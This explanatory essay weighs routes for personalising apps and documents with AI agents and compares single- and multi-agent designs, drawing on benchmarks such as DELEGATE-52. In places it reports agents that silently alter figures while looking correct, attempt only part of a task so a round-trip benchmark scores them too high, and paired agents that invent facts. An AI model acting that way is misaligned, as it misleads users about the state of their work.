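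Agents do most of their work before the user sees a patch. A computer-use agent, which looks at the screen and clicks and types as a person would, explores the program and records its controls. A coding agent uses these records to write the patch. In practice the two roles overlap, because the coding agent also directs the exploration and calls a smaller model to locate buttons. The patch has one file for its logic and another for details of the program, such as what its buttons look like and where they lead. This let the researchers use the same logic for a pop-up menu in both PowerPoint and Overleaf, an online document editor.

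A runtime then keeps the patch and the program synchronized. In PowerPoint, one patch adds a slider for text size. When the user drags the slider, the runtime enters the new size in PowerPoint's own text-size box. When she types a size into that box, the runtime reads it from the screen and moves the slider. It does this quickly by comparing parts of the screen with images saved during the build. The coding agent is no longer involved, but some patches still call a language model, including one that checks the tone of a message.

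The closest example to the treasurer's confirmation box is a patch for Slack, a workplace messaging program. It covers the send button with a copy that looks the same but asks the user to confirm. The patch doesn't change Slack's code or require the company's cooperation.

The evidence for Interface Quilt is a set of demonstrations the researchers built in PowerPoint, Slack, Overleaf and two design programs, Affinity and Fusion. These demonstrations show that the method can work across quite different programs. The researchers don't report a trial with other users or how often patches fail in everyday use, and they say the system is not yet suitable for end users to customise programs themselves.

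The program must run at the same window size as during the build, because a change in size, display scaling or layout can leave a patch in the wrong place. Each round of building and testing can take tens of minutes, and the system takes over the computer while it explores. Values the program does not display are also hard to find, since the system may have to click through several panels to reach them. Some patches monitor the screen continuously, which could expose private information.

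Interface Quilt can also fail to recognise that two buttons do the same thing. One patch counted how often a user had tried each feature in Fusion, but it counted "create sketch" twice because the button had a different icon in a drop-down menu. In an expense app, a similar mistake could put a confirmation box on the main delete button and leave the one in a side menu unprotected. A patch that has slipped out of place is just as dangerous, because Interface Quilt lets clicks outside a patch through to the program underneath, so the treasurer could press the real delete button without a warning.

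### Changing the source code

An agent with the source code can put the confirmation inside the delete function, where it applies to every button that calls the function. If the program is open source, one of the user's own agents can edit and compile the code, and another can test it. Most mobile apps are closed source, however. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Functional Testing for Malleable Mobile Application Driven from User Intent*, propose a method for tailoring such apps while the maker keeps the code.

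The proposal's main example is almost the same as the treasurer's. A user of ColorNote, a note-taking app, complained of often deleting notes by mistake and asked for a confirmation window or an undo option. Under the proposal, the user sends such a request to the maker in ordinary language. A language-model agent on the maker's systems edits a copy of the source code, and the maker compiles it into a separate version of the app, called a personal build. After testing and approving the build, the maker sends it only to that user. The user never sees the code, and other users don't get an option they didn't request.

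Wang and colleagues list nine other requests, including a Bengali version of a document reader and adjustable paragraph spacing in a reading app. Several would suit many users, so the proposal makes more sense for needs that few people share, such as a report layout that one funder requires.

This service is still a proposal. The researchers built and evaluated a tool for the testing step, and they list the rest of the process among the open problems. The agent may misread a vague request, break a working feature, or make the app slower or less secure. The maker has to check every build for these faults, but has little reason to do so unless users pay for the service or might otherwise leave.

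### Choosing a route for the treasurer

For both requests, the treasurer's system should first check the app's settings for a suitable option, because one would take almost no effort to use and the app's maker would maintain it. If there isn't one, the system should handle the two requests differently.

The confirmation box has to work wherever she can delete an expense, which rules out a separate generated page. If the maker offers a hook that runs before every deletion, a small module is the best choice. Otherwise, the maker has to change the source code or, if the app is open source, an agent can change it for her. An overlay would do as a stopgap on her office computer, provided she knows it may miss some ways of deleting. It wouldn't protect her on her phone.

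A generated interface suits the restricted grants much better. It can show restricted and unrestricted money separately by reading a copy of the accounts, and it needs no permission to change them. If the app shows a balance of £18,000, of which £11,000 belongs to restricted grants, the new page should show £7,000 available for rent. A mistake on the page would leave the accounts intact, but the treasurer could still overspend if she relied on the wrong figure.

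Before generating the page, the system should check that the app records which grant paid for each expense. If the app does not, no interface can work this out from the balance, so the treasurer would have to label the old expenses herself or check an agent's suggestions against the grant letters.

### When the maker updates the app

An update can undo a change without giving any sign that it has done so.

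| Route | What an update may do | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Setting or module | Remove the option or alter the hook | The feature is still on and still works |
| Generated interface | Change the format of the exported data | Totals match the app, and every restricted grant appears |
| Overlay | Move or redesign a control | The patch covers the right control on every screen |
| Personal build | Conflict with the personal change, or add a feature it does not cover | The changed feature works, including with anything new |

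The treasurer's grants page could be wrong even if its total matches the app's balance. If an update renamed the column that marks restricted grants, the page might count all £18,000 as available for rent. The page should therefore stop and display an error when the column is missing, rather than treat every grant as unrestricted.

With a personal build, the maker has to combine each update with the user's change. If both alter the same lines of code, the conflict is obvious. A conflict is harder to notice if, for example, the maker adds a way to delete an expense by swiping it, and the swipe runs new code that bypasses the old delete function. The two sets of changes combine without an error, and the confirmation box still appears when the treasurer presses the button, but a swipe deletes the expense without showing the box.

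If the maker cannot combine the changes in time, the treasurer must choose between keeping her confirmation box and installing the update, which may contain security fixes. Each additional user also adds work. A maker with 10,000 personal builds and an update each month would have to produce and test 120,000 builds a year. Even if agents handled 99% of them correctly, the maker would still have to find and deal with the other 1,200. A maker that receives the same request from hundreds of people can avoid most of this work by turning the change into an ordinary setting.

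## Adapting and editing documents for one user

An agent working on the treasurer's annual reports has two different jobs. One is to write a version for the donor, which should differ from the original because the agent chooses what that reader needs and leaves out the rest. The other is to correct a figure in the accounts, which means changing it wherever it appears and leaving everything else alone. An agent that summarises well may still make mistakes in a correction, so each job needs its own checks.

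### Recasting a report for a reader

The technology company Cognizant built a system that summarizes the company's annual report, about 100 pages long, for an individual reader. According to Cognizant's *How We Turned a 100-Page Annual Report into a Personalized Briefing* (2026), the system builds a user profile without asking the reader any questions. A coordinating agent receives the address of the reader's LinkedIn page, and another agent calls a tool that collects the reader's job title, employer, career history and recent posts for the profile.

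About 25 agents then receive the profile. Each covers one section of the report, such as financial performance or risk factors, and returns a summary only if the section contains something relevant to this reader. Another agent combines the summaries into one text. Before delivery, a validator compares every number in the text with the source and sends any it cannot verify back to be corrected.

Cognizant tried the system with two profiles. The summary for its chief AI officer covered AI strategy, platforms and revenue, while the one for a healthcare analyst covered the health sciences business and its risks, so the profile does affect what the system selects. Cognizant claims that the validation makes the output trustworthy enough to act on, but it reports no error rate, reader evaluation or comparison with a single agent that reads the whole report.

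A developer who copies this design should change the profile first. A LinkedIn page shows what somebody likes to discuss in public. If the charity's trustee posts mostly about youth work, the system may select the youth projects and leave out that the charity is short of money for rent. One sentence from the treasurer would work better, such as "She is a trustee and must judge whether we can cover our costs." Nobody would then need to collect the trustee's posts.

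Dividing the report by section creates another risk, because a figure can be separated from the note that qualifies it. Suppose the finance section gives the charity's balance as £18,000, but a note 20 pages later says that £11,000 of it is restricted grants. The finance agent returns £18,000, and the agent covering the notes returns nothing because the note looks technical. The validator finds £18,000 in the source and approves it, although only £7,000 is available to pay rent. If the report never prints the £7,000, a validator that only searches for matching numbers would also reject the correct answer. The validator needs to check what each number measures, and it should redo any subtraction itself.

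The correction loop can also do harm. The benchmark paper *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that agents damage correct work when falsely told it is wrong. A validator should therefore send the relevant source passage with its objection, and the agent should be free to reject the objection. This kind of validator can't catch omissions because it checks only what the summary contains. To catch them, the developer needs a list of facts that each reader's version must include.

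### Editing a document that must stay correct

Suppose the treasurer discovers that £2,000 she recorded as general income belongs to a restricted grant. The balance is still £18,000, but restricted money rises to £13,000 and the money available for rent falls to £5,000. Rent is £1,000 a month, so a promise of seven months' rent must be changed to five. The other grants and the receipts must stay as they are.

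*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives a long series of edits. The Microsoft researchers' benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments across 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), five to ten possible editing tasks, and related files that the tasks do not require.

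Grading an edit normally requires a correct answer to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided needing one by pairing every instruction with another that reverses it. In one pair, the model splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would restore the original. Each step runs in a new session, so the model cannot see the original ledger when it merges the files.

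A program written for each field then extracts the content of the original and the restored document and compares them. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing it as 0.2 kg does not. The score after k interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ_{k/2})

Here s is the original document, ŝ_{k/2} is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1. The main experiment tested 19 models over ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Each round trip after the first started from the document the previous one produced.

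| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three strongest models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. Python code was the main exception. Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions, and 17 of the 19 models did so in Python. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 fields, more than any other model.

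Repetitive, highly structured documents were preserved better than ordinary prose. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, science and engineering documents averaged 97.3%, structured records such as ledgers 91.5%, and everyday documents such as recipes 89.9%. An annual report combines accounts with prose, so success with code is weak evidence of how well an agent will preserve one.

### How the errors add up

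Claude Opus 4.6 kept 73.1% of the content after 20 interactions, equivalent to an average loss of about 1.6% of the remaining content per interaction. The loss was faster at first. The model kept 94.2% after two interactions, equivalent to losing about 2.9% in each. At that rate, only 55% would have remained after 20 interactions.

The losses slowed partly because the tasks began to repeat. Most environments had fewer than ten tasks, and repeating an edit causes less new damage. In a smaller test with one environment per field, GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% when it repeated a single task for all ten round trips, but 66.9% when the tasks varied. A user who asks for 20 different changes may therefore lose more than the main results suggest. The damage continued after 20 interactions, and GPT-5.4 had fallen below 60% by 100.

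Most of the average 1.6% loss came from sudden drops rather than gradual decline. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least ten points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures caused 86% of the losses for Claude Opus 4.6, and about half of its runs had at least one within 20 interactions. The treasurer therefore still has to check the fourth edit even if she finds no mistakes in the first three.

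A user can't rely on spotting missing content to catch these errors. Weaker models mostly deleted content, but deletions explained only 22% to 27% of the losses for the two Claude models. In the remaining cases, the content was still in the document but was wrong. For example, a report can keep its length and headings while some of its amounts have changed.

### Tools, longer documents and unneeded files

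In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out every changed file in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python code. All four did worse with tools, by about six points on average, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. This is unexpected, because an agent that can change one line at a time ought to do less damage than one that rewrites the whole file.

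This result depends on the harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. The harness in the experiment had no tool for replacing a single passage, and its writing tool overwrote the whole file. A model could make a small change by writing a Python script, but GPT-5.4 used scripts alone for 45% of its edits and wrote out the files itself for 49%. These tools did not help, but better ones might. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026, calls the benchmark a stress test and its harness simplified. It says that commercial systems can reduce the losses with verification and specialised tools, but gives no figures for any such system.

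In a test across five fields, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens after 20 interactions, but only 59.9% of those ten times as long. After two interactions the gap was much smaller, at 97.3% to 90.1%. Unneeded files also did more harm over time. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20. A short trial would have missed most of both effects. Giving an agent only the section it has to change and the records it needs makes sense for accuracy as well as privacy.

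A developer can have another model compare the two versions to check for damage, but model judges tended to be too generous to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate the similarity of each pair of documents from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the scores from the specialised programs, where 1 would mean that both put the documents in the same order. When the two documents were similar in length, so the model could not use a large difference in length as a clue, the correlation fell to 0.47. At that level, the ratings accounted for about 22% of the variation in the scores.

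The judge had to give one overall rating. A reviewer that checks one named figure at a time might do better, provided it does not make the same mistakes as the writer.

### Limits of the round trip

Every task in DELEGATE-52 has to be reversible, which rules out condensing a report, changing its tone or permanently deleting a section. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model preserves content while rearranging it, not how well it would condense the treasurer's accounts into two pages for a trustee.

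A model can also score high without doing the work, since returning the file unchanged both times would earn 100%. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 steps. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of them. But in 16.7% they had attempted only part of it, and a half-finished edit is easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high. A low score does not show whether the edit or its reversal caused the damage.

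The test is also harsher than normal work because nobody checks the document between steps, whereas the treasurer might notice a missing grant and restore it before asking for another change. The scores are best read as a warning about letting an agent make many edits unchecked, not as a prediction that her report will lose a quarter of its content.

### Results from newer products

Newer models have since superseded those tested in DELEGATE-52. GPT-4o scored 14.7% and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%, so newer models may well do better on the same test. Microsoft's follow-up note reported no newer results.

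The closest recent evidence comes from a different benchmark. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested three products on 170 editing tasks involving spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. Each task specifies what must change and what must stay the same. In one, the product has to correct California's electricity total in a workbook, in a chart on a slide and in the related conclusions, without changing the raw records or the figures for other states. A product passes a task only if it satisfies every check.

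| Product | Easy tasks passed | Medium tasks passed | Hard tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (model labelled gpt-6-sol) | 42 of 50 | 44 of 70 | 0 of 50 |
| WorkBuddy | 43 of 50 | 37 of 70 | 0 of 50 |
| Doubao | 29 of 50 | 35 of 70 | 0 of 50 |

Codex made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks, but failed eight of them because a hidden worksheet became visible, which may not matter to the user. Some of WorkBuddy's failures on medium tasks were more serious. It reportedly replaced a formula for an average with its current value, which would be wrong once the data changed. In another document, it updated a payment deadline but dropped the condition that the invoice must be compliant.

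The hard tasks each involve a spreadsheet, a presentation and a text document, and some include partial approvals or late changes. The products failed every hard task, but one failed check is enough to fail a task, so the files may still have been useful. However, the failures were not all technicalities, as Codex averaged 44 out of 100 on the checks for required changes alone.

Wu and Wu did not have people review the results, and they acknowledge that their checks may reject some acceptable wording. The products also differed in retries and possibly in budgets, so the table is not a fair ranking. Still, it suggests that newer products have trouble when one correction affects other parts of the files. The benchmark paper *DocOps* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which agents complete local edits but lose track of the document's overall state.

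### Writing with other people's agents

An annual report often has several authors, and each may use their own agent. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2025) reports a study of 30 people in 14 teams, who had a week to write together in a shared editor. Any team member could create an agent by describing its role and skills, and the whole team could see, use and change it.

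The agents posted suggestions as comments and could not edit the text themselves. A writer decided whether to add each suggestion or replace the selected passage with it. Writers could tag an agent in a comment, run a saved task by hand, or set a task to start automatically, for example when everyone had gone offline.

The teams created 39 agents. People treated an agent's description as its creator's property, and creators made ten of the 11 recorded changes to existing agents. One participant said he would not want to return to his agent and find it changed. But most teams were comfortable using each other's agents. Designers of a shared editor can therefore let each person control their own agent while everyone uses its suggestions.

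Participants strongly preferred suggestions they had asked for. Agents running tasks posted 376 of the 468 comments, but only 16 of the 152 suggestions that people inserted or copied came from comments an agent had started. The acceptance figures exclude one team whose activity the system did not log. People complained that the agents left too many comments and wrote too much in them, and some disliked the idea of an agent working while they were away. Although no agent could change the text by itself, 23% of participants did not feel in control of it.

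Users disagreed about how many agents they needed. Those who wanted quick help with tasks such as grammar often thought one was enough, while others wanted several points of view, such as a reviewer's and a professor's. Both groups treated the agents as tools rather than teammates.

Most participants were academics or students, and the prototype used GPT-4o mini, a small model already old at the time of the study. Participants might have trusted a better model more. Lehmann and colleagues also did not test whether the agents improved the finished texts. The study supports using comments as a safe default, particularly when two people's agents have conflicting instructions for the same paragraph, because the writers can see both suggestions before either changes the text.

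### Making an edit safely

Before an agent makes the treasurer's £2,000 correction, the system should save a copy of the approved accounts that no agent can alter. It should produce the trustee's, donor's and auditor's versions directly from those accounts, because if it made one version from another, a mistake in the first could pass to the second. When the treasurer rewrites a paragraph by hand, the system should store her change separately so that she doesn't lose it when the system makes a new version from changed accounts.

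The agent should then propose small replacements instead of rewriting the whole report, giving the location, the exact old text and the new text for each. An ordinary program makes a replacement only if it finds the old text exactly once at that location, and it leaves everything else unchanged. The treasurer can read five short replacements far more easily than 20 new pages. The harness that Laban and colleagues used had no such tool, so their results do not show how much it would help. The tool should prevent accidental changes elsewhere in the report, but the agent could still overlook a passage that needs changing.

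To catch an overlooked passage, the system needs a list of everything that depends on the £2,000. It can then extract the facts from the old and new reports and compare them with the list:

| Fact in the report | Before | Required after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Total balance | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| Restricted grants | £11,000 | £13,000 |
| Available for rent | £7,000 | £5,000 |
| Months of rent covered | 7 | 5 |
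| All other grants and receipts | As recorded | No change |

The edited document would fail this comparison if the agent added £2,000 to the total balance, or if it corrected the table but still promised seven months' rent. A program can do the arithmetic and compare the records without relying on a model's judgement. In a spreadsheet, it should also check the formulas, the hidden sheets and the links between charts and their data. Text documents also need more than a visual check, because the benchmark *WordEval* (2026) exposes failures in Word files that comparing the visible text or screenshots would miss.

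Prose is harder to check. A program can compare the names, dates and amounts in a paragraph, but it may not detect a change from "the funder has agreed to extend the grant" to "the funder is expected to extend the grant". The treasurer has to read the changed passages alongside the old wording.

If a check fails, the system should restore the saved copy and retry the edit. An agent asked to repair the damaged file instead might treat an error as part of the original.

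## Choosing between one agent and several

One agent could change the treasurer's app or write all three of her reports. Dividing the work among several agents may save time and keep each agent's context short, but the messages between them use tokens and can leave out information.

### The main arrangements

A channel is a pair of agents that can exchange messages. A system of n agents has n − 1 channels if one agent is an orchestrator and the others exchange messages only with it, so five agents need four channels. If every agent may talk to every other, the system needs n(n − 1)/2 channels, which is ten for five agents and 45 for ten.

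| Arrangement | Channels among five agents | Cost | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does the whole job | Not applicable | Lowest | Nobody challenges a misreading, and a long job can overfill the context |
| Fixed pipeline: each agent works on the previous one's output | 4 | Rises as later stages reread earlier work | An early mistake shapes everything after it |
| Orchestrator with workers | 4 | High, because the orchestrator briefs the workers and reads their results | A bad division of the job, or a bad summary, affects the whole result |
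| Independent parallel agents, whose results a final step joins | None between workers | Moderate, with some duplicated work | Nobody compares the results, so errors pass straight through |
| Peers that talk freely | 10 | High, and rises fastest as the group grows | Agents settle on a wrong answer together, or lose track of what they decided |

### Dividing a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of group: independent agents, an orchestrator with workers, peers, and a hybrid in which an orchestrator's workers could also talk to each other. They tested 260 combinations of these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. All the arrangements had the same tools and task prompts, so they could reach the same information. The researchers also matched the number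 of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per trial, which a group had to divide among its agents.

| Task | One agent succeeded | Orchestrator with workers succeeded | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
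| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Averaged across all groups and tasks, performance was 0.3% lower than with a single agent, but results varied widely by task. All four kinds of group outperformed a single agent at financial analysis, by 57% or more, and did worse at planning, by 39% to 70%. Of the four, groups of peers did best on web searches and office tasks, with gains of 9.2% and 5.6%.

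The traces suggest why. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and none had to wait for the others. In the game, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. The group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the agents' messages used up tokens the group needed for planning.

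The software result is less certain than it looks in the table. Each model attempted only 20 software faults per arrangement, so its success rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Combining results from eight models reduces this uncertainty, but a difference of 1.6 points is still too small to matter to a developer.

Kim and colleagues also propose a threshold: once one agent succeeds about 45% of the time, adding agents tends not to help. They derive it from a regression in which the benefit of more agents is proportional to

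0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is one agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit falls to zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below this. The second number also lost its statistical significance when the researchers allowed for similarities between results from the same set of tasks. The threshold is a good reason to try one agent first, but a developer should not treat it as a cut-off.

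The paper also reports "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for an orchestrator with workers. These figures are estimates of extra work in the traces, not extra failures. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, only 1.18 times the 53.4% rate for one agent. An orchestrator with workers failed 53.7% of the time, almost the same as one agent.

### What a group costs

A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Independent agents averaged 11.4, peers 26.1, an orchestrator with workers 27.7 and the hybrid 44.3. The hybrid took about six times as many turns as the single agent and succeeded slightly less often.

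The token budgets may not have been equal. An orchestrator with workers used about three times as many tokens per success as one agent, though the two succeeded almost equally often. The orchestrator and workers must therefore have used more tokens in total, so the matching probably left out some of the tokens used for messages.

Kim and colleagues fit the formula 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 to the number of turns used by groups of n agents, which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning in groups of more than three or four. However, the best size varied, and groups using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

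*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a higher figure for building applications, where token use per agent was lowest with around eight agents. Total token use still rose with each agent added. Eight agents using 10,000 tokens each would cost more than four using 15,000 each, so a developer paying the bill should look at the total.

If the budget allows for only some strong models, they are probably better used as workers than as the orchestrator. In web searches, groups with strong workers and a weak orchestrator beat groups with weak workers and a strong orchestrator, for all three companies' models.

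*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared five groups of agents but did not include a single agent. Each group used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the probabilities of 100 events from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The groups had the same tools and information, and web search was switched off. The researchers deliberately let the amount of computing vary between groups because they regard it as part of each arrangement's cost.

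They scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For example, an estimate of 70% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of research, analysis and forecast | 0.153 | $0.36 |
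| Independent agents, averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Peers that criticise each other's estimates | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Peers that continue until they nearly agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

No group beat the market's own prices, which scored 0.152. None of the ten pairwise differences between groups was statistically significant in the standard test. The strongest evidence was against making agents agree, but it was only suggestive. On the questions that every group answered, the orchestrator's score and the independent agents' score differed by just 0.0002.

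Cost differed much more clearly than accuracy. The orchestrator cost three times as much as averaging independent estimates, with no visible gain in accuracy. The exact prices depend on how the program resends and stores text. The paper's account of its token limits is also inconsistent, since it describes a 12,000-token stopping rule that no group triggered but reports average use of 15,000 to 55,000 tokens.

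Averaging agents' answers works for probabilities but would not work for the treasurer's accounts. If two agents report £5,000 available for rent and a third reports £7,000, the average of about £5,667 is wrong whichever figure is correct.

### When each agent knows only part of the problem

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse two agents do when each has half the facts. The researchers wrote 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent could usually solve, such as finding a route through a maze or scheduling meetings. In the maze, each agent saw only some of the squares, and the two had to exchange messages to find a route. The researchers tested 11 models, with 50 attempts at each kind of puzzle.

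The collaboration tax is one agent's score with the complete puzzle minus the score of two copies of the same model that are each given half of it. On average, pairs scored 28% lower than the single agent. The weakest models lost about half their score, and the strongest lost much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone on constraint-satisfaction puzzles.

That comparison gives the single agent an advantage, because it receives the puzzle in one piece. The researchers therefore ran a control in which one agent received both partial views and had to combine them itself:

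| Type of puzzle | One agent, complete puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and spaces | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relationships | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraints | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

For routes and spaces, combining the views lowered performance by 0.049 and working as a pair lowered it by a further 0.273, so about 85% of the loss came from coordination. Sun and colleagues did not give the pairs and the single agent equal computing, but the pairs had plenty. They could exchange messages for up to 50 rounds, while the single agent with the complete puzzle gave one answer and reviewed it once.

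The pairs often invented facts, failed to ask for missing ones, or accepted an answer without recalculating it. Instructions to cite sources, ask questions, write down the combined facts and recalculate recovered about 38% of the loss (95% interval roughly 24% to 52%). Scores fell further with a weaker partner. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone, 0.932 with a copy of itself, and between 0.706 and 0.756 with GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model.

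The experiment used artificial puzzles and forced the agents to share information that a developer could often give to a single agent. The result matters most when a developer cannot do that, for example because one agent is allowed to read the donors' records and another is not.

*CooperBench* (2026) is closer to the treasurer's app because it tests agents that write code together. It reports that they do much worse than a single agent given the same total workload. The amount of work therefore doesn't explain the gap, but differences in computing or information could contribute to it, since these may not have been equal. Still, the result agrees with those from the puzzles, and coding is work that people already give to agents.

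### The dispute between Anthropic and Cognition

Two companies published apparently opposite advice in June 2025. One of them, Anthropic, described a research system in which a lead agent delegates to others. According to passages quoted on Arize's community forum, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. Anthropic also said that, compared with a chat, agents typically use about four times as many tokens and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many.

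Dividing 15 by 4 suggests that a group uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. If the groups in the test did so, some of the 90.2% gain may have come from using more tokens rather than from splitting the work. Kim and colleagues' results on financial tasks are better evidence that splitting the work can itself help, because a large gain remained when the reasoning budgets were equal.

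Yan (2025) of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* that most people should not try to build multi-agent systems. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, his first principle is that agents should share full traces rather than individual messages. A worker that receives only a short assignment has no record of what other agents have already decided and may misinterpret its task. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares this problem to a game of telephone and uses a copy of the game Flappy Bird as an example. If one agent draws the background and another draws the bird, for instance, each may make reasonable choices that look wrong together.

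If five agents each read the full traces of the others' work, none of them has the short, focused context that was a reason for dividing the job. A single agent doesn't need to share traces because its earlier decisions are already in its context.

Cognition has since partly changed its position. In April 2026, Yan (2026) returned to the subject in *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*, and Cognition (2026) announced that it had built "a few specific flows" with several agents into Devin. eChai Ventures' *Should I build one agent or a team of agents working together?* (2026) summarises the new rule as allowing extra agents to research or review, as long as only one writes.

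This rule removes most of the apparent conflict with Anthropic, because Anthropic's evidence came from research, which is mostly reading, while Cognition's warning came from coding. Ten agents can read the same grant letter without changing it, and a lead agent can compare what they report. If two agents edit the same file, each makes choices that the other may not see, and someone has to reconcile them afterwards. The rule also fits Kim and colleagues' results, in which groups gained most when workers gathered separate information and gained nothing from collaborating on software.

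### Working out whether a group pays

Suppose one agent costs 1 unit per job and succeeds 70% of the time, while a group costs 4 units and succeeds 80% of the time. If a success is worth V units, the average return is 0.7V − 1 for one agent and 0.8V − 4 for the group. The group is better when

0.8V − 4 > 0.7V − 1

or V > 30. In general, a success must be worth more than the extra cost divided by the extra probability of success, here 3/0.1. If a unit is 50p, the group pays only when a success is worth more than £15. The cost should include the time a person spends checking the work, which can easily exceed the price of the tokens.

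The threshold depends heavily on how much more often the group succeeds. If the group succeeds 75% of the time, the threshold doubles to 60 units. If the success rate rises from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with a group, as in the financial tasks, and the group still costs three units more, the threshold is only about 11 units. A group that succeeds no more often than one agent is worth using only if its speed justifies the extra cost.

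If an undetected failure also does L units of damage, the condition becomes V + L > 30. For example, if a wrong rent figure would lead the treasurer to overspend by hundreds of pounds, that risk could justify using a group even when the value of the report alone would not, provided the group makes the mistake less often.

Instead of using a group, the treasurer could run one agent and retry when it fails. If a reliable test can recognise success and the two attempts fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. The second attempt is needed only 30% of the time, so the average cost is 1.3 units, and the single agent beats the group on both cost and success. In practice, an agent that misunderstands a request will often misunderstand it again. If it always fails on the same jobs, retrying leaves the success rate at 70%. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) summarises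 earlier research as finding that simpler designs generally do better when cost and computing are equal, and that repeated sampling from one model often matches a group.

A developer should ideally measure these probabilities on their own tasks, but small differences are hard to detect. They would need about 290 tasks for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 70% success rate from an 80% one at the usual 5% significance level. A developer with 20 past requests can detect only a very large improvement. If a trial of that size shows no clear gain, the cheaper arrangement is the sensible choice.

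### A rule for choosing

The evidence favours starting with one agent. Several agents are worth trying when each can finish its part of the job without information about the others' decisions, when their changes overlap little or not at all, and when somebody can check the results without relying on the agents' own confidence. Even then, the extra successes must be worth the extra cost.

A job that meets only some of these conditions may need a smaller group or a different division of the work. If the parts are separate but the result is hard to check, for example, more agents will produce more material for a person to read. If agents must share a file, one of them should do all the writing. A developer may also separate agents for security, so that the one reading strangers' emails cannot open the accounts. Security can justify the extra coordination, but it doesn't mean the group will do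 better work.

The treasurer's confirmation box is a job for one agent. The delete button, the bulk deletion and any swipe gesture may all use the same code, so two agents would have to agree on every change. A program can easily check the result by trying each kind of deletion and confirming that the right records remain. If a test fails, the same agent can use the error message to try again.

A second agent could review the change, because reviewing does not alter the code. It should receive the treasurer's original words as well as the altered files, so that it does not rely on the first agent's interpretation. A good list of tests probably makes this review unnecessary for a confirmation box, but it is easier to justify for a change to how the app calculates restricted money, where a mistake could do much more harm.

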